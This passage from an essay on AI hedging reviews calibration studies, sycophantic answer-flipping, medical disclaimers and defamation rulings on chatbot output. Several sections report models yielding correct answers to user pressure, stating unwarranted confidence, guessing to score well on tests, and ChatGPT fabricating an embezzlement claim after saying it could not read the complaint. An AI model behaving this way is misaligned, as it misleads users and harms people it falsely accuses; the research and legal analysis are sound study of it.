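In 2024 Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva used this kind of estimate to define a score for faithful calibration, which is how well the confidence a model expresses in words matches its intrinsic confidence. They found the match poor, but tested only proprietary models on two sets of short factual questions. In *MetaFaith* (2025), Liu, Yona and colleagues extended the work to 16 models and 10 datasets.

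The score needs a number for how decisive each claim sounds. A judge model supplies it, using examples based on how people interpret such phrases. In Liu and Cohan's version, sentences with "likely" average 0.71, "we believe" 0.75 and "almost certain" 0.93. The faithfulness of an answer is then

*F* = 1 − the average gap between decisiveness and confidence.

If the model's confidence in the date 1932 is 0.8, the flat claim "The bridge opened in 1932" has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.8. "We believe the bridge opened in 1932" would have a faithfulness of 0.95.

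Models are often very consistent, so a simple average of *F* would give a high score to a model that never hedges. Liu and colleagues therefore give every level of confidence from 0 to 1 equal weight, and such a model then scores only 0.5.

Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the 16 models' scores averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. The models mostly made flat statements, even when their answers to a repeated question disagreed. The averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several simple requests to express uncertainty, chosen separately for each dataset. Two established methods for matching a model's confidence to its accuracy made scores much lower. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and creative works, GPT-4o-Mini's score fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one method and 0.21 with the other.

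Liu and colleagues propose a prompting method, also called MetaFaith, in which a strong model writes a system instruction for the model under test, which needs no retraining. The most successful instructions describe the model as highly aware of its own confidence and include examples of hedging language. Average scores were up to 0.30 higher than with no instruction and up to 0.24 higher than with a simple request, with little effect on accuracy. People who compared the answers preferred MetaFaith's to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

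The examples of hedging language seem to account for much of the improvement. On PopQA, the full method raised GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75, and a version without the remarks about self-awareness still reached 0.68 or 0.69.

The score can also rise when none of the hedges track the model's confidence. The next table shows what a model with answers at every level of confidence would score under each of four ways of wording its claims.

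| How the model words its claims | Score |
|---|---|
| Flatly, every time | 0.50 |
| At random, anywhere from "almost no chance" to certainty | 0.67 |
| With the same middling hedge every time (decisiveness 0.5) | 0.75 |
| Exactly in line with its confidence | 1.00 |

A model that called every claim "about even" would score 0.75, as high as GPT-4o-Mini with MetaFaith, although it would only be repeating a blanket disclaimer. The score can't distinguish softer wording everywhere from hedges in the right places, so part of MetaFaith's gain could come from softer wording, though this comparison doesn't show that it does.

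A correlation gives at least a rough measure of whether models' hedges track their confidence. Liu and colleagues also checked whether models sounded more decisive on the datasets where they were more confident. Even when the models were asked to express uncertainty, the correlation was statistically significant in only two of the 16.

### Whether a model's hedges have meanings of their own

These scores assume that models use "perhaps" to express the same level of confidence as people do. A model might instead write "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.9. That would mislead a new user, but someone who knew the habit could correct for it. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets to see whether models have stable habits of this kind.

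They give each hedging phrase, or marker, a score for each model and dataset. If *n* sentences contain the marker *E*, its score is

score(*E*) = [conf(*s*₁) + conf(*s*₂) + … + conf(*s*ₙ)] ÷ *n*.

A marker's score is the model's average confidence in the sentences where the marker appears. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its score is 0.7. Liu and Cohan left out markers that appeared fewer than ten times and treated the absence of any hedge as a marker too.

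The system instruction told the models to convey their uncertainty by hedging and asked for "only your hedged answer". The results therefore describe the meaning of hedges that a model was told to produce, rather than spontaneous ones.

Within one task, each marker went with a fairly consistent level of confidence. For GPT-5, a marker's score from one set of questions differed by an average of 0.11 from the model's confidence in new sentences with that marker. The average error rose to 0.26 when the new sentences came from a different dataset, the largest increase among the 13 models. A user who had learned how confident GPT-5 is when it uses "probably" in science questions could badly misjudge its confidence when it uses the word elsewhere. Qwen3-32B's error rose only from 0.11 to 0.13.

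Differences in difficulty between datasets explain some of the shift. For several models, including GPT-5, the same marker went with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. "I think" may mean something like "less sure than usual for this kind of question", which is useful to a reader who knows how confident the model usually is on such questions.

But a marker can have a small error and still be uninformative. Gemini 3.1 Pro had errors of only 0.08 and 0.12, but its confidence was nearly the same whichever marker it used. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of its markers' scores was about 8% of the mean, compared with 16% for GPT-5. If "possibly" and "almost certainly" both go with a confidence of about 0.9, a reader can easily predict the confidence behind either phrase but learns nothing from which one the model chose.

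Liu and Cohan also tested whether models at least rank their markers in the same order from task to task. They used rank correlation, where 1 means the order is identical on two datasets and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Most models had high correlations when unhedged sentences were included, but not after Liu and Cohan removed them.

| Model | Error, same task | Error, different task | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, hedged sentences only |
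|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Qwen3-1.7B is an exception. For the other models, much of the apparent order came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. So a reader may be right to trust an unhedged sentence from one of these models more than a hedged one, but has little reason to trust "probably" more than "possibly".

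The same paper adds to the doubt about MetaFaith's gains. When Liu and Cohan told four of the models that they were highly aware of their own confidence, the markers' scores moved closer together for all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. The prompt made the choice of hedge less informative about the model's confidence, even though this kind of prompt improves the match with human readings.

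### Hedges that nobody asked for

Ordinary users rarely tell a chatbot to hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied how often five open-weight models hedged without being told to when answering 142 factual questions. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers.

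The hedges carried some information, but users couldn't rely on them to catch mistakes, because three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. If someone took one right and one wrong answer at random and guessed that the less assertive one was wrong, tossing a coin when they sounded equally assertive, they would be correct about 56% of the time.

Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a crucial detail missing. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined in about a third of these cases and answered the rest. Their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but they hedged 27% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions, compared with 22% for the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption.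 Ignorance of the subject is a weak excuse for this, because the question itself gave the models a reason to doubt their answers.

The low rates may partly reflect the study's design. The system instruction asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging, and the raters grouped "likely" with plain statements. The study also measured whether answers were right, not how sure the models were, so the models may have been sure of some of their unhedged mistakes.

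### How training could separate hedges from confidence

Models first learn to write by predicting human text. When a historian writes "I think it was 1932", the hedge reflects her evidence or her wish not to embarrass a colleague. A model that learns to reproduce the sentence doesn't acquire her evidence. It can learn which topics and tones go with "I think" without learning to use the phrase when its own answers to a question vary.

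*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ordinary models with versions trained to imitate another model's long chains of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B's writing fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its confidence, estimated from its internal activity, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. The retrained model questioned and corrected itself more often. These hedges appear in the reasoning and not necessarily in the final answer, but users who read the reasoning may take them as signs of doubt.

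The next stage of training usually rewards answers that raters prefer. A model can learn to hedge everywhere if raters like a modest tone, or to drop its hedges, even on doubtful claims, if they like confident answers. Raters usually can't tell which claims the model is unsure of, so either preference tends to weaken the link between its hedges and its confidence.

Liu and colleagues' results for Tulu 3 8B, an open model with published versions from each training stage, fit this explanation. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.40 before training on preferred and rejected answers and −0.08 afterwards. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.65 in the base model and −0.09 in the version trained to follow instructions. But these correlations use averages over whole datasets, and Qwen2.5 7B had almost no correlation at either stage. Tulu's faithful calibration with the best prompts also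 rose slightly during training, from 0.52 to 0.55. Perhaps the later stages made it better at following a request to hedge without teaching it where to hedge.

Tests may also be to blame. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that many tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would score 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by declining, so it should guess. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and the model should decline.

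This argument explains guessing better than misplaced hedges. On a test that marks only the date, "I think it was 1932" gets the same mark as "It was 1932". The test doesn't encourage misplaced hedges, but it gives a developer who trains for high marks no reason to match hedges to the model's confidence. Sadi and colleagues note that the argument predicts models will usually guess when a question lacks a crucial detail, without signalling the guess in their wording, which is close to what they found.

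### Signals of uncertainty inside the model

There is good reason to think that models have a usable sense of their own uncertainty even when they hedge poorly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models multiple-choice questions and estimated the models' confidence from the probabilities they assigned to the options. Then they asked the same questions with an extra option to decline. The models declined more often when their confidence had been low, and confidence predicted declining far better than the alternatives, such as the content of the question.

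Researchers tested whether confidence affects how often a model declines to answer by altering it directly in Gemma 3 27B. They compared the model's internal activity on questions it had answered with high and low confidence, then used the difference to raise or lower its confidence. The model declined less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it. So at least one model has an internal signal of uncertainty that affects whether it answers.

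The models' own confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", also helped to predict when they would decline to answer, even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for the probabilities. The ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Putting confidence into words seems to preserve only some of the information.

Declining is easier than hedging because it requires only a confidence cutoff, while a good hedge requires a phrase of the right strength. This may be why Liu and Cohan found a fairly stable contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences but little order among the hedges. The models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment were also told to be cautious and given an explicit option to decline, neither of which a chatbot has in ordinary use.

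A model may not have a single internal confidence for its hedges to match. Gani and colleagues estimated confidence from a model's internal activity, from the probabilities of the words it chose, and by restarting its reasoning partway through and checking whether it took the same next step. The rank correlations with how decisive the step sounded were 0.21 for internal activity, 0.45 for word probabilities and 0.16 for restarts. Word probabilities may correlate best partly because they depend on the phrasing itself. The same hedge can therefore seem to fit the model's confidence on one estimate but not on another, and most of the findings about hedging above rely on repeated answers alone.

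Gani and colleagues also tried a MetaFaith prompt on reasoning models. Accuracy improved, but faithful calibration hardly changed on any of the three estimates. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that instead rewrites the model's answer afterwards to fit a separate estimate of confidence, and this worked better than prompting. A user could learn a good deal about a claim from such a system's hedge, even though the model that produced the claim didn't choose the hedge.

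### What models do after hedging

Nobody seems to have tested on a large scale whether models keep relying on a date after hedging it. One such test would be to ask a model that hedged the year a bridge was built how old the bridge was in 1950. The closest evidence comes from experiments that challenge a model's answer and record whether the model changes it.

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) had nine models give verdicts on 200 moral dilemmas. Another model identified the kind of argument each verdict rested on and asked the questions that kind of argument invites. For example, an argument from consequences invites the question of how likely those consequences are. Two judge models then scored the replies.

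The models contradicted or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of the scored defences. Much more often, they kept the verdict and qualified it. Replies that weakly supported the verdict contained about 13 words like "might" and "could" per 1,000, compared with 9 in the better replies. Henselmans and colleagues found that the models usually added these qualifications without retracting anything, so in this setting a hedge looks like a retreat to a weaker claim.

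The result may not apply to the bridge case. Unlike a date, a moral verdict can become conditional. These hedges also came after the challenge, whereas a chatbot's "I might be wrong" usually comes before one, and the questions didn't argue for a different verdict.

Models change their answers much more often when the challenge includes an argument for a different one. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. Qwen3.5 35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama 3.1 8B 97.3%. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the rate by 7 points on average.

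The answers that models later abandoned contained more hedges from the start than the ones they kept, as one would expect if the hedges marked weaker claims and weren't just disclaimers. But the subject of the question could explain some of the difference. Models abandoned 81% of their correct answers about moral disputes and 21% of those in elementary mathematics, and they may simply hedge more on moral questions. A stronger test would compare hedged and unhedged answers from the same model on the same subject.

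Other studies measured whether models give way more often when they are less confident. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that models yielded to a user's objection more often when they were uncertain of their answer, by an average of 11 to 28 percentage points depending on the dataset. For GPT-5.4, the increase was about 16 points on two sets of questions. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that six of eight models were more likely to follow misleading information when their confidence was low. The correlations were weak, between 0.16 and 0.23 in magnitude, and Claude showed none.

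So a model's uncertainty often affects whether it stands by a claim, which makes it more surprising that its wording so often doesn't show that uncertainty. Models can also show no doubt after changing an answer. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) recorded models' stated confidence on a set of visual reasoning tasks before and after a user disputed a correct answer. When the user repeated the same wrong assertion three times, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, gave up a large share of its correct answers. Its average stated confidence rose by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a user who had talked it into a mistake would have seen no sign of doubt in the confidence it stated for the new answer.

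## Caveats in deployed chatbots and in court

Most people read a model's answers inside a product, and the company behind the product adds its own caveats. It puts notices around the chat window, writes terms of use that few people open, and trains the model to hedge in some situations. When a false answer harms someone, a court may have to decide how these caveats affected what the answer asserted.

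### Notices and terms of use

OpenAI warns in its terms that output "may not always be accurate", according to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), an article from an American think tank. It also tells users not to treat output as their only source of facts and says they "must evaluate Output for accuracy". The first warning describes the product, much as a footer does, and gives a reader some reason to be less confident in every answer. The last statement instructs the user to check the answers, so the company can later argue that she was responsible for a mistake she failed to catch.

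The Chinese company DeepSeek used to have a vaguer notice. Mondaq's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that it told users they were dealing with an AI system and that its replies were "for reference only". This is an odd phrase for a warning, since people use reference books to check facts. It suggests that the reply has no official standing, like an unofficial translation of a contract, but it doesn't say that the reply may be false.

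Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, began investigating DeepSeek in June 2025 for allegedly failing to warn users about false output. It closed the case with a decision of 16 December, and Reuters reported the announcement in January (*Italy closes probe into DeepSeek*, 2026). A later statement (Italian Competition Authority, 2026) also covers similar cases against the French company Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI. The authority closed all three cases without finding an infringement, in return for binding commitments. The companies put permanent disclaimers in Italian below their chat windows and agreed to warn people, before they register or pay, that the content may be unreliable and needs checking.

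The authority treated the caveat as information about a product, like a maximum load printed on a ladder. It didn't consider whether a particular answer counted as a claim, or who should pay for a false one. A warning that people see before they register comes too early to retract or weaken an answer, but it can affect which chatbot they choose and how they plan to use it. The experiments on footers don't settle whether the line under the chat window helps people catch mistakes.

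DeepSeek also promised to invest in technology that reduces false output, although no available technology can prevent it entirely. GALA's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that the authority seemed to appreciate this commitment because it addresses the cause of the problem. Greater accuracy also helps users who have stopped noticing the footer.

### What developers ask models to do

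OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. For questions beyond the model's knowledge, the first version, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

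The order alone doesn't tell a model when to hedge. Suppose the five results are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right. On average, the model's three options earn:

- confident answer: 4*p*
- hedged answer: 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- no answer: 2

At *p* = 0.5, all three responses average 2 points. Above that, a confident answer scores highest on average, and below it, declining does. If the ranking's points are evenly spaced, a model therefore never gains by hedging. Hedging is the best choice only if a confident mistake scores much lower than a hedged one. If a confident mistake scored −8, a confident answer would average 12*p* − 8 points, which beats hedging only when *p* is above 0.9. The model should then hedge when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.9, and decline when it is below 0.5.

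The ranking assumes that a hedge weakens a claim. If a hedge retracted the claim, a hedged answer would have the same value as no answer, whether it was right or wrong. If the hedge only disclaimed responsibility, a hedged answer would help the user as much as a confident one when right and mislead her as much when wrong.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have and which the company also uses in training. It asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and tells it not to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary by thezvi, lists "calibrated" among the honesty properties.

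The constitution's calibration standard is stricter than van Elswyk's positional norm, which allows strategic hedging. An archivist who knows the date but says "I think it was 1932" to avoid an argument isn't calibrated, because she sounds less sure than she is. The constitution therefore also treats a hedge as weakening a claim, but requires the hedge to match the speaker's actual confidence.

Neither document shows that models follow it. In Liu and Cohan's tests, the confidence behind GPT-5's hedges varied considerably between sets of questions, even though OpenAI had published its ranking before releasing the model. But the documents do show that developers intend a model's hedges to distinguish one answer from another, which the developers' own notices can't do.

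### Disclaimers in medical answers

Models also produce caveats about their qualifications, such as "I am an AI and not qualified to give medical advice". Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often these appear. They put 500 common medical questions to 17 language models, three times each, and searched the answers for statements that the model wasn't a medical professional. They didn't count advice to see a doctor, because it isn't about the model's own limits.

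| Year of the model's release | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The decline was large, but probably less steady than it looks from these averages. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. Most of the 2024 figure comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers. If 7.5% is a simple average of the nine models, the other eight averaged about 1%, so most models had nearly stopped adding disclaimers by then.

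Sharma and colleagues also showed 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions to models that can interpret images. They report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second number is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, still added disclaimers to 26.9% of its answers about mammograms and 68.8% of those about chest X-rays. A simple average of the four models would be about 10%, which is a smaller decline.

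The researchers queried the models through APIs, so the counts don't include any footer that a company adds in its app. A patient who got the same answer in a chat window might still have seen a general warning below it.

The disclaimers seem to have followed the topic more than the model's confidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. The study didn't measure confidence, but the model can hardly have been that much surer about drug interactions. With images, disclaimers were more common when the condition was serious. GPT-4 Turbo included one for 34% of mammograms overall and 52% of those in the most suspicious category. A tumour can be both serious and easy to see, so a patient can infer from such a disclaimer that a mistake would matter, but not that one is likely.

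The one sign of a link between disclaimers and reliability was that models that interpreted the images more accurately added fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. Better models may have less to warn about, or newer models may simply have been both more accurate and less inclined to disclaim. The comparison is also between models, so a patient can't use it to decide which of one model's answers to doubt.

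Sharma and colleagues recommend that developers put a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapt it to the seriousness of the case. Adapting it is the more useful part of the proposal, because if every answer says that the model isn't a doctor, readers soon ignore the sentence as they would a footer.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of the website AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington state's attorney general. When Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't access the internet or read documents, but when he kept trying, it produced a summary. According to this summary, the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl realised within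 about an hour and a half that ChatGPT had made this up, and he never published it.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the test under Georgia law is whether readers could reasonably understand a statement as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have understood the summary that way.

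She relied on both the caveats and Riehl's knowledge. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists OpenAI's repeated warnings that ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information, ChatGPT's statement that it couldn't open the link, and its note that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit began. Riehl also had the real complaint to check against and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things.

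On this ground, the caveats changed what ChatGPT had said. They did more than weaken the accusation, because a weakened one, such as "I think Walters embezzled money", could still damage him. In effect, Cason found that the summary had never made a factual claim. But Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes a more cautious passage of the ruling, which says that a reasonable user like Riehl wouldn't have believed the output stated facts "without attempting to verify it". Someone who checks a claim before believing it is still treating it as a claim. If needing to be checked were enough to stop a statement from being a factual claim, a rumour from a known gossip wouldn't be one either.

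The ruling doesn't separate the effect of OpenAI's general warnings from that of ChatGPT's remarks about this particular lawsuit. The general warnings applied equally to the false summary and the accurate one, so they can't explain why Riehl should have treated the two differently. ChatGPT's remark about the link does explain it. Combined with the summary, it amounts to "The complaint accuses Walters of embezzlement, but I haven't been able to read it", which is close to a Moorean sentence spread over a conversation. According to the ABA Journal, OpenAI's expert also testified that the output itself contained "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags". The case therefore gives little support to a company whose only caveat is a general warning in a footer.

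The warnings also helped OpenAI on the second ground, fault. Walters had to show that OpenAI was at least negligent and, because he is a public figure, that it acted with "actual malice", meaning that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Cason counted OpenAI's efforts to reduce mistakes and to warn users about them as evidence against malice. On this ground, the warnings mattered as evidence of OpenAI's care, not because they changed what the summary said.

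Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make things up. Cason rejected this argument because it would make developers liable for every mistake, however careful they had been. She also found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false. OpenAI was in much the same position as the historian in the preface paradox, who expects errors but can't say where they are.

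The third ground concerned damages rather than caveats. Walters conceded that the summary had caused him no actual damage, and he couldn't claim punitive damages because he hadn't requested a retraction. Goldman thinks we can learn only limited lessons from such a weak case, but he points out that lawsuits of this kind have no future if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim.

AEI welcomes the ruling because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to check what chatbots tell them. The incentive to reduce errors comes only from the part of the ruling about fault. If a warning alone could stop an output from counting as a statement of fact, a company could avoid liability by adding one, however often its model was wrong. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts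 will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust chatbots more. She adds that Walters would probably have struggled in England too, because a claimant there must show serious harm to his reputation, which is difficult when the only reader didn't believe the statement.

### Two German rulings

German courts have been less willing to interpret a statement differently because a machine wrote it. LG Hamburg (2025), an order from the city's regional court, concerns a post by Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. In August 2025, Grok replied to a user with a list of organisations that it said depended heavily on state funding. One of them, a German association, denied receiving any such money. xAI had a chance to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true. On 23 September, the court issued an interim order forbidding xAI to repeat the claim, with a fine of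 up to €250,000 for each breach.

The court saw no reason to think that X users discount a statement just because an AI wrote it. It noted that Grok describes its statements as based on facts, so users are likely to give them *particular* weight. This general assurance has the opposite effect of a blanket disclaimer, making every claim sound firmer. The court also held that xAI had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on its account, which roughly matches the proxy view of chatbot assertion. The court didn't discuss any warning about mistakes, so the order doesn't directly contradict *Walters*, but it does show that a company's general remarks about its chatbot can count against the company as well as for it.

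LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May from a regional court in Munich, deals more directly with what users know about AI. A publishing house and a related company complained about the AI-written overviews that Google shows above its search results. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the name of the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam". One overview for that search began by confirming that the business was known for dubious practices. It had mixed the publisher up with unrelated companies, and the first source it cited, a law firm's article, didn't mention the publisher.

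Google argued that sensible users can see from the links that an overview summarises other people's websites, and know not to trust AI blindly. In effect, it was relying on a caveat that everyone already has in mind. The court accepted that users may know this but held that a person who makes a false statement is liable even if readers could discover the truth by looking further. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers whose front pages make a complete claim that the article inside corrects. The court added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone regarded it as unreliable and had to check every link.

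That last point applies to any company that presents its chatbot as a source of answers and then denies in court that the answers state facts. If a disclaimer meant that false answers made no factual claims, true answers would make none either, and users would have little reason to ask. But the Munich court also noted that nothing in the overview indicated its content might be unreliable. A prominent warning inside the text might therefore have changed the result, although the court's reasoning about further research suggests that it wouldn't have helped much.

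The court also banned the milder wording in one of Google's overviews, which said only that there were "indications" of scams. It treated the accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, which normally has more protection than a factual claim, but found that this opinion rested on a false connection with other companies. This fits the idea that a hedged statement still makes a weaker claim, and that someone is answerable for it.

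The court also held that the overviews were Google's own statements, because Google offers the AI and controls its algorithms. Yet when it weighed Google's freedom of expression, it gave the opinion less protection because an algorithm had produced it and it didn't express anybody's conviction. Google was therefore held responsible for a statement that nobody at Google believed. The law can assign responsibility for a statement without first finding that anyone believed it, though a philosopher might find this uncomfortable.

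The contrast with *Walters* comes partly from what the claimants wanted. Walters wanted compensation and had to prove fault, so OpenAI's warnings could help show that it had been careful. The publisher wanted Google to stop, which a German court can order without finding fault. In such a case, evidence of care is irrelevant, and a disclaimer can help the company only by changing what readers take the statement to mean, which the one in Munich failed to do.

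### Starbuck v. Google

In October 2025, the American activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements by its AI products, including false accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google doesn't claim that any of the statements were true. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot and dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit against Google in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026).

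Google, like OpenAI, argued that its disclaimers prevented any reasonable person from relying on the statements and counted against actual malice. Adams held that she couldn't assess either argument yet, because Starbuck's complaint didn't mention a disclaimer and Google hadn't supplied a proper evidential basis for one. She wanted to know what the warnings said, how prominent they were, and whether the people who read the statements about Starbuck had seen them. *Walters* was not a precedent for dismissing the case early, because Cason had ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and knew.

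These are sensible questions to ask about any footer. But Riehl was one experienced user, and the court could read his whole conversation. Starbuck alleges that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 people, many of whom may have known much less about chatbots than Riehl did. Delaware law also doesn't require him to show that a reader believed the statements, so Google can't win just by showing that some readers were as sceptical as Riehl.

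Starbuck supposedly got the figure of 2,843,917 by asking Google's own AI. He also alleges that the AI's output included an admission that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people like him. Google objected that Starbuck can't claim that its AI habitually fabricates and then rely on its output about itself. Adams replied that at this stage she had to accept anything that was possible, and that an unreliable system's output might still be true on these points. Google's objection is strong as a matter of evidence, because models can produce confident accounts of their own workings that have no basis.

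Two of Starbuck's allegations could make the disclaimers less useful to Google than they were to OpenAI. He says he wrote to Google's legal department twice in the weeks before the first of the 22 statements, and that it did nothing. If the letters identified the falsehoods, Google knew of particular errors and not just that errors were likely. He also says the falsehoods were deliberate, and Adams noted that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects an intentional false statement. Caponetto and Marsili's example of the broken trophy suggests that most people would still call an intentional false statement a lie if it came with a disclaimer.
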